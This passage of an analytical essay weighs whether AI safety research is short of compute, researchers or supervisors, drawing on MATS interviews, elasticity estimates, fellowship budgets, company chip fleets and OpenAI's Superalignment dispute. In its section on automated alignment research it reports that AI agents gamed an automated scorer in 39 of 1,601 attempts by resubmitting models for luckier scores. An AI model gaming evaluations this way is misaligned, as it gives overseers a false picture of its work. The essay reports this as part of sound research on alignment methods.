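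Following the same researchers over time would help to distinguish crowding from the effect of weaker newcomers. Crowding lowers everyone's output, while weaker newcomers lower the average without affecting what established researchers produce, provided everyone has their own equipment. On a shared server the two can combine, because weaker newcomers' runs delay better ones.

It is unclear whether recruits to AI safety are getting weaker. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the decline in ability comes mainly from the expansion of college education, which has little to do with the recent growth of safety research. A small field that gains money and prestige may well attract stronger people than before.

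### Too few supervisors

MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety through fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors is a major bottleneck for technical organisations, even those with money to hire. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations prefer recruits who need little supervision, and they turn away many promising juniors.

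A shortage of supervision is a form of input crowding, because supervision is a rival input, but it needs a different remedy from a shortage of compute. Doubling the chips would not help a junior researcher who doesn't know which experiment to run, and it would give supervisors more results to check.

The shortage also depends on how fast the field grows. Suppose a researcher needs T years of experience before supervising others, nobody leaves, and the field grows by a fraction g every year. Today's supervisors are then everyone who was in the field T years ago, and the number of juniors per supervisor is

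(1 + g)^T − 1

If T is five years, a field that grows by 20 percent a year has 1.5 juniors per supervisor, and one that grows by 50 percent a year has 6.6. The ratio stays high while growth is rapid, but it falls by itself once growth slows.

Selective hiring can hide the loss from a funder who looks only at papers per employee. If organisations hire only people who can work almost alone, output per employed researcher may not drop, while the loss falls on applicants who never get a post.

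The interviews are better evidence that the shortage exists than of its size. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, and it chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. It also asked about hiring and skills, so the answers can't show whether supervisors are scarcer than chips. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but were held back by bureaucratic limits on headcount, which more supervisors would not solve.

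MATS reports that senior engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept poor code uncritically. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If so, senior researchers would have fewer people to supervise but more machine-written work to check.

### A shortage of chips or of money

Safety researchers buy so few of the world's chips that adding more researchers barely affects the price. If 600 of them used eight GPUs each, they would use 4,800 in total. One frontier developer has a fleet of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it). Even if all 4,800 GPUs were H100s, they would equal less than 0.3 percent of that fleet. If that fleet were the entire market, and every 1 percent of additional demand raised prices by 2 percent, doubling the number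 of researchers would raise the price by only about half a percent.

On this view, the limit is the researchers' budget. Suppose a funder has 200 to spend, a researcher and a unit of computing each cost 1, and output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula with a at 0.5. If the funder pays for 100 of each, output is 100. If it pays for 160 researchers and 40 units of computing, output is a fifth lower, at 80, even though it could have bought more computing at the same price. With a budget of 400, split evenly, output is 200, so each researcher produces 1, the same as with an even split of 200.

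The objection is largely right about chips that anyone can rent. The loss is just as large, since researchers with too few chips produce less whatever the reason, but the remedy is different. The funder needs a larger budget or a better split between salaries and computing, and a dedicated cluster helps only if it supplies computing more cheaply or conveniently than the market.

Giving laboratories unrestricted cash would help distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of money. If they promptly rented more chips, they had been short of money. If they tried to rent more but met waiting lists or refusals, the chips themselves were scarce. If they spent the cash on salaries, they probably did not consider chips their main constraint. Doubling every laboratory's chips would not distinguish the two shortages, because output would recover in both cases.

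One reply to the objection is that some inputs are not for sale at any price, such as the compute that a frontier developer allocates internally. A safety team there cannot use a grant to outbid the product teams, so the company's priorities, rather than the world's supply, limit how much compute it gets.

The reply also holds for models that developers keep to themselves, but excluding all outsiders does not cause crowding, because one more outside researcher takes nothing away from the others. Crowding begins when a developer admits a limited number. If it accepts ten outside teams a year and the number of equally qualified applicants grows from 20 to 40, each team's chance of access falls from a half to a quarter.

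### When research money raises pay

An organisation can attract senior researchers by offering higher salaries, but if few people can do the work, this mostly moves them from one employer to another. The field gains a supervisor only if the person comes from outside it, for example from capability research.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found this problem in American science. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so when the government spent more on research, a significant part of the money went into higher wages. This was particularly true for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work related to defence. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on his paper, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers got no such increase. Goolsbee calculated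 that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Companies without government money also had to pay their scientists more, so public spending displaced some private research.

The American government was a large buyer of scientists' labor, and the number of scientists grew slowly, so part of its money only raised their pay. Safety researchers, by contrast, are small buyers of chips and can get more of them at almost the same price when they have more money.

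The split between additional scientists and higher pay depends on the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage by which the number of scientists grows when pay rises by 1 percent. A 1 percent increase in total spending on salaries pays for about e/(1 + e) percent more scientists. If e is 0.5, a third of the increase goes to additional scientists and the rest raises pay. The supply of chips to a small buyer is so elastic that nearly all the extra money goes to additional chips.

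Slow supply can also produce a low λ without any duplicated work. If e is 1, doubling the salary budget adds only 41 percent more scientists. If each is as productive as before, output also rises by 41 percent, and comparing output with spending gives a λ of 0.5. This may be one reason Sequeira and Neves found higher estimates in studies that measure research effort by labour.

Bloom and colleagues tried to remove the effect of pay by dividing research spending by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. This corrects for a general rise in graduates' pay, but not for a rise limited to particular specialists, such as the physicists in Goolsbee's data.

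Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argued that research subsidies work only if the supply of scientists responds, and that the education system was not producing that response. The same reasoning applies to supervisors in AI safety. A grant that raises existing supervisors' salaries does less for the field than one that pays them to train others, although the trainees will take years to become supervisors.

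## Whether researchers can make do with less computing power

A shortage of chips does a field little harm if its researchers can replace experiments with thought. They can plan each run more carefully, drop the least promising ideas, or try an idea on a small model first. But eventually they have to test the idea on a model of the size that matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far thought can replace experiments. People who argued about its value for AI research used to borrow a figure from other industries. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Tom Davidson, discusses one such argument, which used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

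### Spending at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate from AI companies' own choices. Their data cover DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although those ranges add up to 25. For each observation they needed four quantities:

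- *Staff:* headcounts from the data company PitchBook, which mix researchers with all other employees.
- *Wages:* financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, with job postings, salary websites and news reports filling the gaps.
- *Price of computing:* the rental price, per calculation, of the GPUs that each company probably used that year.
- *Research computing:* one third of the computing that went into training the company's published models. The Information, a news outlet, had reported this ratio for OpenAI in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied it to every company and year.

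They then assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and computing for the research it wants to do. Write w for the wage and p for the price of computing. The constant-elasticity production function then implies

ln(K/R) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

So σ is the slope of a straight line through the data. Whitfill and Wu gave each company its own constant and found a slope of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, computing power and researchers are strong substitutes.

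Their second version starts from the idea that researchers need experiments rather than calculations, and that a useful experiment has to be some fixed fraction of the size of the company's largest training runs. If T is the computing used for training, the number of such experiments is

E = x × K/T

where x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Putting E in place of K in the production function adds one term to the equation:

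ln(K/R) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

With this term included, the estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

### Why one change reverses the answer

The same accounts can support both results. Suppose, for example, that wages stay constant for several years while the price of a calculation falls to a quarter of what it was, and that a company responds by using 16 times as much computing per employee.

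1. If researchers need calculations, the input has become four times cheaper and the company uses 16 times as much of it per employee. Since 16 is 4 squared, σ is 2.
2. Suppose that the company's training runs also grew 16-fold. An experiment of the same relative size now takes 16 times as many calculations at a quarter of the price each, so it costs four times as much as before.
3. Each employee has 16 times the computing, but each experiment uses 16 times as much. The number of experiments per employee has not changed.
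4. If researchers need experiments, the input has become four times dearer and the company has not cut back on it at all. So σ is 0.

In both readings, the company spends four times as much on computing per employee. When an input's share of spending rises, that suggests it is a substitute for other inputs if it is getting cheaper, and a complement if it is getting more expensive. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

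They also repeated both estimates with other samples and prices.

| Data used | σ, counting calculations | σ, counting experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but the first column fits that description poorly. Computing would cap research output at 0.89 but not at 2.58.

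The second column looks steadier than it should, because research computing is always a third of training computing in these data. That makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. It also puts T on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 percent of research and development computing going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, only the constant would change, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both estimates.

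A paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describes Whitfill and Wu's 2025 findings as inconclusive. It suggests that companies give teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Even a reliable σ for these companies would not measure σ for safety research, because it would describe progress in making AI models cheaper to train, at organisations that buy both inputs and can choose the mix. Many safety researchers cannot choose. Frontier developers also have little use for a new training method unless it works at full size, while some safety questions have nothing to do with size. Safety researchers can learn more from the condition that separates the two estimates, which is whether informative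 experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

### Steady computing, growing experiments

If they do have to grow, a researcher with a constant supply of computing can run fewer of them every year. The growth rate of experiments per researcher is

g_K − g_R − g_T + g_x

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce. At that pace, a researcher whose computing and ability to extrapolate stay the same can run 75 to 80 percent fewer experiments each year. In the eight-GPU laboratory, a three-day run would take 12 to 15 days a year later if it had to stay the same size relative to the frontier run. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they would benefit the experiment and the frontier run in the same proportion.

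Companies also fare worse when computing is counted this way. Their computing per employee rose, but the number of frontier-sized experiments they could run fell by 18 to 34 percent a year, even though they had about 3.3 times as many chips each year. Because their staff also grew, the number of experiments per employee fell even faster.

The remaining term, g_x, can cancel all of this. If a run of the same absolute size stays informative while frontier models grow, x rises as fast as T, and a constant amount of computing power remains as useful as before. So the premise that researchers can't easily do without more computing power depends on the kind of safety work they do and on whether findings from small models hold for large ones.

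### Computing needs of different kinds of safety work

The computing time a safety project needs ranges from almost none to thousands of GPU-hours a week. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is at the low end. It is a conceptual argument that AI agents doing alignment research could make serious errors that neither they nor humans notice. Some of the runs in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) are at the high end. In that paper, agents trained open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to behave better.

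| Kind of work | Example | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Bowkis and colleagues on undetected errors | Almost none |
| Evaluation through a paid interface | Audits by Chen and colleagues that use a Claude model as auditor and judge | 100 short conversations for each trained model, with the Claude model on its developer's service |
| Interpretability on open-weight models | The *SAFER* study of reward models | About 435 GPU-hours in total |
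| Fine-tuning of small models | One training method in Chen and colleagues | About half an hour on one H200, a more recent Nvidia chip than the H100 |
| Training at larger scale | A week of work on a model with 72 billion parameters in Chen and colleagues | About 16,000 H100-hours |

For researchers who test models through a paid interface, a chip shortage means a bill or a usage limit, and a grant can cover the bill. Researchers who host the audited model themselves also need chips to run it.

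The choice of model matters most in interpretability and fine-tuning research, because the same method needs far more computing power on a larger model. The main experiments by Chen and colleagues used models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters and trained each method for half an hour on one chip. In the run on the 72-billion-parameter model, 12 agents had eight H100s each for seven days and produced 227 trained models that were scored. That is about 70 H100-hours of reserved time per scored model, and even the 72-billion-parameter model is one that anyone can download.

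This table does not cover research on how frontier models learn in the first place. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the effect of a new method for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, may become clear only after millions of dollars of computing. Few outside safety groups could pay for such a run, and none could replace it with more careful reasoning.

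### Findings from small models on larger ones

The history of the Muon optimizer suggests that researchers can learn a lot from tiny experiments. Muon, which adjusts a model's weights during training, began in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where the current record is under two minutes. According to METR, developers have since adopted Muon widely, although the contest's models are far smaller than any frontier model.

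Chen and colleagues tested whether safety methods found on small models also work on larger ones. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception or giving in to a user's false belief, they took a method that agents had found on a small model and repeated the training on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement held on test questions that the agents had never seen, and the larger models also did at least as well as before in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the methods carry over to modestly larger models, but a model 4.7 times as large as one with 2 billion parameters still has fewer than 10 billion.

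Methods developed on small models can fail on much larger ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The models had 4 billion and half a billion parameters, so each training run took less than two hours. One of the best methods recovered 78 percent of the performance gap between the weak model and a properly trained strong one. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. The method relied on the untrained model's own preferences between two answers, and these were too weak on production data to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of drawing out those preferences would have worked, and they tried only one idea, so the failure is a reason for caution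 but doesn't show that such methods generally fail on larger models.

Research on efficiency also suggests that part of what researchers learn about large models barely shows up in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress has made pretraining about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at frontier scale.

Some failures also do not occur in small models. Chen and colleagues excluded any test on which the untrained model scored close to zero, because such a score may reflect a lack of ability rather than bad behavior. The rule is sensible for measuring improvement, but under it a field restricted to small models cannot study failures that require skills only large models have. A modest server may well be enough to study sycophancy or refusals for years, but small models may be no substitute for large ones in studying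 how a model deceives its overseers over several days of work.

### AI agents as researchers

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could relieve a shortage of researchers, but they make a shortage of chips worse because they use chips to read and write code and need more for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat the computing that runs agents and the computing for experiments as separate inputs. They found no public data on how much AI companies spend on computing to run agents.

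Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips and no human staff, and each chip can either run one agent or supply one unit of experiments. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the laboratory does best by using 50 chips for each, which gives an output of 50. If the agents then become four times as productive, it does best by moving chips away from them, to about 33 for agents and 67 for experiments. Output rises to 89, a gain of less than 80 percent, because experiments are now the scarcer input.

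*Our latest work*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If companies kept the same division of chips between agents and experiments, they would have had about 77 percent more agent labour for each unit of experimental computing than a year before. Agents can therefore increase competition for a laboratory's experimental computing even if it hires nobody and its supply of chips more than doubles.

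Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies the chips that run the agents and leaves experiments out. The model divides AI research into many tasks, of which agents can do a share α. Let L be the number of human researchers and X the labour that agents can supply with the available chips, measured in researchers. With σ at 0.5, research output is

1 / [α²/X + (1 − α)²/L]

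as long as α is no higher than X/(L + X). With 100 people and chips for the equivalent of 300 more, output is 100 when agents can do none of the tasks, 300 when they can do half of them, and 400 when they can do three quarters. After that it stays at 400 however many more tasks they master, because the same chips are spread over more work. More chips alone also reach a limit. When agents can do only half of the tasks, output cannot exceed 400 even with unlimited chips, since people still have to do the other half.

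Tadepalli fitted the model to recent trends and drew the uncertain inputs at random many times. In 80 percent of the draws, progress was limited more by how much research agents could do per unit of computing than by the range of tasks they could do. The calculation assumes that σ is below 1 (the central value is 0.61), which means that research tasks are complements, so the result is not evidence that they are.

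In two cases where agents ran large experiments, most of the money went on the experiments. METR had agents try to speed up NanoGPT training with continuous access to four machines full of H100s, and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR considers its set-up wasteful, and this was capability research, but the share was similar in Chen and colleagues' work. Their agents spent a week on each larger model. That took about 2,000 agent-hours, which would cost about $8,000 at the $4 an hour the paper reports for its main experiments. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the chips for experiments cost about $32,000, or 80 percent of the total.

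### Ten alignment failures on a small budget

The main experiments by Chen and colleagues are the best test so far of how much safety research AI agents can do with few chips. For each of the ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and submitted the code to an automated monitor, which rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used test questions. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests of the failure. A method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities. The agents could see one another's results and code.

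Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. Training them all at half an hour each would take about 800 GPU-hours, or a little over four days on eight GPUs, not counting the chips that ran the agents and the tests. Anthropic, where part of the team works, reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

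Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The humans had up to eight hours each but could not run experiments and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore more informative about the value of trying many ideas, which took chips as well as labour, than about who has better ones.

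The agents' fixes weakened the model in ways that the check on general abilities was too coarse to detect. All ten of the reported methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

The agents seem to have run out of useful things to try before they ran out of computing power. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different ranks for two of the failures and found that a mid-ranked method was almost as safe as the winner. In the week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the best result came 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions improved on it. More chips of the same kind would have added little to that run.

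But the half-hour limit also affected which methods the agents tried. They rarely used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because it did not fit into half an hour on one GPU. More thought could not have produced reinforcement learning results within that limit.

Wen and colleagues argue that alignment research has more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Their nine agents did 800 hours of work for about $18,000, including computing. The argument may be true at Anthropic, which has a frontier developer's chips. It also holds best for problems that a program can score, and many important alignment tasks are vague and hard to check, as Bowkis and colleagues point out.

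Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow when failures appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. Five agents with one GPU each tried about 150 methods in 48 hours because each method took half an hour to train. If a single trial took two days, the agents would finish only five in that time. Chen and colleagues propose training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents run only the most promising. This would reduce the computing needed, provided the predictions stay accurate for experiments larger than any in the models' training data.

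## How much computing power safety researchers have

Counting safety researchers and their chips could in principle show whether the researchers are increasing faster, but the available figures cover different groups. Headcounts cover safety researchers, surveys of university hardware cover AI researchers of every kind, and the best estimates of computing power cover whole companies, including the chips used to serve customers.

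### How fast the field is growing

The most detailed public count of technical safety staff is about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from an estimate of about 300 for 2022. That is growth of 26 percent a year. An exponential curve fitted to the data from 2010 to 2025 gives 21 percent, partly because the field grew slowly before 2020.

The count relies on web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, and on the organisations' websites to estimate how many people work there. The list has 70 entries, from the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people to several one-person projects. It contains both overcounts and undercounts. Apart Research, a safety organisation, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The entries for Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30) and OpenAI (15) look low for companies of their size. The list gives 10 people for the Center for Human-Compatible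 AI, a university research group, but a member of the group put its technical staff at about 18. The same person pointed out that the list omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling themselves safety researchers. The omissions probably outweigh the double counting, so 600 is more likely too low than too high.

A list that missed the same fraction of researchers every year would still give the right growth rate. This list gives each organisation's staff numbers only for 2025, which is a bigger problem. The organisations on it that already existed in 2022 had about 400 people in 2025. Growth to the exact 2025 total of 620 was about 15 percent a year if those organisations were already that size in 2022, and faster if they were smaller. The count is therefore consistent with anything from 15 to 26 percent a year.

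Evidence for 2026 is less precise. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staffing at AI companies and concluded that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, well above the 90 on the 2025 list for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined.

Fellowships, which give newcomers a few months of supervised research, are the largest unknown. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate in 2026, three to four times the field's 2025 headcount. If the field kept growing at 21 percent a year, it would add only about 130 jobs in 2026, or one for every 15 to 19 graduates. MATS reports that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, which the review considers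 a probable upper limit for fellowships in general. If 80 percent of 2,000 graduates stayed, the field would more than triple within a year. That seems very unlikely, because organisations already turn away promising juniors for lack of supervisors. The field would double if a quarter to a third of the graduates stayed, and doubling is a reasonable upper limit for 2026.

Fellows also need computing power before they have jobs. If a typical fellowship lasts 12 weeks, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows do a total of 460 to 580 years of work, not much less than 620 employees do in a year. Funders of computing power have to count every fellow, including those who later leave the field.

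### University machines

Universities used to train many of the largest AI models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models and classed as large those in the top quarter for their period by computing used. Academic laboratories made about 65 percent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working without academic partners made about 81 percent of them. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared that year, 16 came from companies alone and one from a university alone.

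The same team collected hardware details from 2,333 papers presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Groups with an author from industry reported machines five times as powerful, on average, as those of other groups. There was a lot of overlap, with some company teams using much the same hardware as academics, though about 30 percent of company teams had better machines than the best-equipped academics.

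Besiroglu and colleagues attribute only part of the difference to academics' smaller budgets. Academic research also covers more topics, many of which need little computing, and companies have commercial reasons to concentrate on large models. Academics also avoided the expense of training large models by studying ones that companies had already trained. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, or closely related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Academics' falling share of large models is therefore a poor measure of how many of them wanted chips and could not get them.

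In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the computing power they could use for a single project. About 60 percent were doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents had four for weeks, or between eight and sixteen for days. Only 10 percent had access to H100s, then the newest type of GPU, and 85 percent had no budget for renting chips from a cloud company.

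Two thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Several complained about queues. One wrote that waits could "sometimes be up to 2 to 3 days" and another that they were much longer before conference deadlines. For 41 percent, the cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limits model size regardless of the queue.

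Khandelwal and colleagues recruited their small sample through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups. People unhappy with their computing resources were probably more willing to respond. Respondents' resources also varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent was looking forward to a national machine with 10,000 H100s.

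These respondents did not have to be safety researchers, but their work was similar to much safety research. Between 70 and 80 percent used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones, and 57 percent used them to analyse models. Only 17 percent trained language models or similar systems from scratch, and all of those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

The rest of the paper is more encouraging. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to reproduce Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model that its developers trained on 64 GPUs in three days. On four A100s, the generation before the H100, it would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best combination of efficiency techniques. Using the right settings saved more time than doubling the number of chips would have. A laboratory can make this improvement only once, though, and a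 model seven times as large would still take 170 days on the same four chips.

### Company fleets in 2026

Companies' computing power has changed since both studies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five frontier developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval |
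|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the more reliable ones because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into H100-equivalents using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it depends on a leaked memo to OpenAI's investors, in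 which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity.

OpenAI's computing fleet had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and grew about 17-fold over the next two years. Spending figures show that growth continued in 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

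The H100 section of the French supercomputer Jean Zay has 1,456 GPUs. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 1,200 times as powerful.

About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving customers, so the size of its fleet overstates what its researchers can use. Input crowding depends on how each researcher's share changes over time, so a gap between universities and companies, however wide, isn't itself crowding. A university researcher who had four GPUs in 2024 and still has four has experienced no crowding in calculations per researcher, but can run far fewer experiments large enough to matter for frontier models.

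### Researchers who worry more about people and data

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed more than 500 AI researchers about what went into their projects and what held them back. Respondents were more concerned about talent and data than about computing power, with little difference between academics and company researchers. The exception was a group who already used a lot of computing power and wanted more.

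The survey by Gelles and colleagues is the best evidence against the idea that chips are the main constraint, and its sample is ten times the size of Khandelwal's. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because Khandelwal and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with their clusters, while Gelles and colleagues compared computing with other inputs. A professor can be unhappy with the cluster but even unhappier about being unable to hire a good engineer.

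The answers also depend on what people have already chosen to work on. A researcher with four GPUs who gives up a project that needs forty for one that needs two will truthfully report no shortage, though the field has lost the larger project. Heavy users have not made that adjustment, which may be why they ask for more. Besiroglu and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation across 25 areas of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. A 10 percent rise in computing-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in the share of papers written only by academics. Academics may have moved away from topics that need a lot of computing power, or companies may just have expanded faster in them.

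Like the other two studies, this survey covers AI researchers in general. Its result agrees with what safety organisations told MATS, which was that they had too few senior people. But safety researchers who train models with AI agents, or who study models with tens of billions of parameters, are more like the heavy users than like the average respondent. The survey also appeared in March 2024, before the agents that now make it easy for one person to run enough experiments to use a whole rack of chips.

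Gelles and colleagues warn that computing subsidies could widen inequalities if nothing is done about talent and data. Only groups with good engineers and a clean dataset can use free GPU-hours right away.

### What a fellow can buy

Fellowship budgets are among the few figures that are specific to safety researchers and change over time. MATS, for example, raised its computing budget per fellow severalfold in less than a year.

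| MATS cohort | Length | Computing budget per month | Stipend per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | about $4,300 | about $5,400 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Winter 2027, technical tracks | 12 weeks | up to $16,000 | $6,400 |

For the whole summer programme, MATS offered $12,000 for computing and a $15,000 stipend, which the table converts to monthly amounts. In the autumn, it moved to three cohorts a year and introduced monthly computing budgets. In the winter, it doubled the maximum budget for technical fellows from $8,000 to $16,000 a month, 3.7 times the summer amount, and kept the maximum for other fellows at $8,000.

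The price of an H100 on a one-year rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI, but prices have since risen. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) puts the increase in the price of a GPU-hour since the start of 2026 at about 30 percent and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Safety researchers have to pay the higher price too, so a fixed budget buys them about 23 percent fewer GPU-hours.

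At $2.60 an hour ($2 plus 30 percent), the summer budget pays for a little over two H100s running day and night, and the winter maximum pays for more than eight. Even if prices rose by another 30 percent between the two cohorts, a technical fellow could still buy 2.8 times as many GPU-hours in the winter as in the summer.

Larger experiments could cancel this gain. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, or 2.4- to 2.8-fold over the seven and a half months between the two cohorts. A fellow whose experiments had to grow at the same rate could run only 2 to 17 percent more of them, if prices also rose by the extra 30 percent. A fellow who studied the same open-weight model throughout could do nearly three times as many runs. Most fellowship projects are probably closer to the second case, since 12 weeks leave little time for anything like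 frontier training.

The new budgets also give computing a larger share of what MATS offers fellows. Computing was 44 percent of a summer fellow's combined stipend and computing budget, and it is up to 71 percent for a technical fellow in the winter. Since chips also became more expensive, this suggests that computing and labour are complements. The inference is weak, because MATS doesn't maximise profit, its donors may have become more generous, and fellows now have AI agents that also cost money. Some of the budget may go to services that run models instead of to rented chips.

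MATS is also one of the most prestigious programmes, so its budgets are weak evidence of what other fellows receive in 2026. Still, the sums are small. Giving 600 researchers $16,000 a month each would cost $115 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a day.

### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

At a frontier developer, safety researchers' computing power depends on how the company divides its chips, and money is seldom the obstacle. The best-documented dispute over this concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more intelligent than people.

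When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over four years. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. The team had a quarterly budget and could request extra capacity between budget meetings, but according to Kahn's six sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely turned those requests down.

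After resigning, Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He also accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman replied that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model, and promised more testing of models under development. In the passages Kahn quotes, they neither confirmed nor denied the shortage, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

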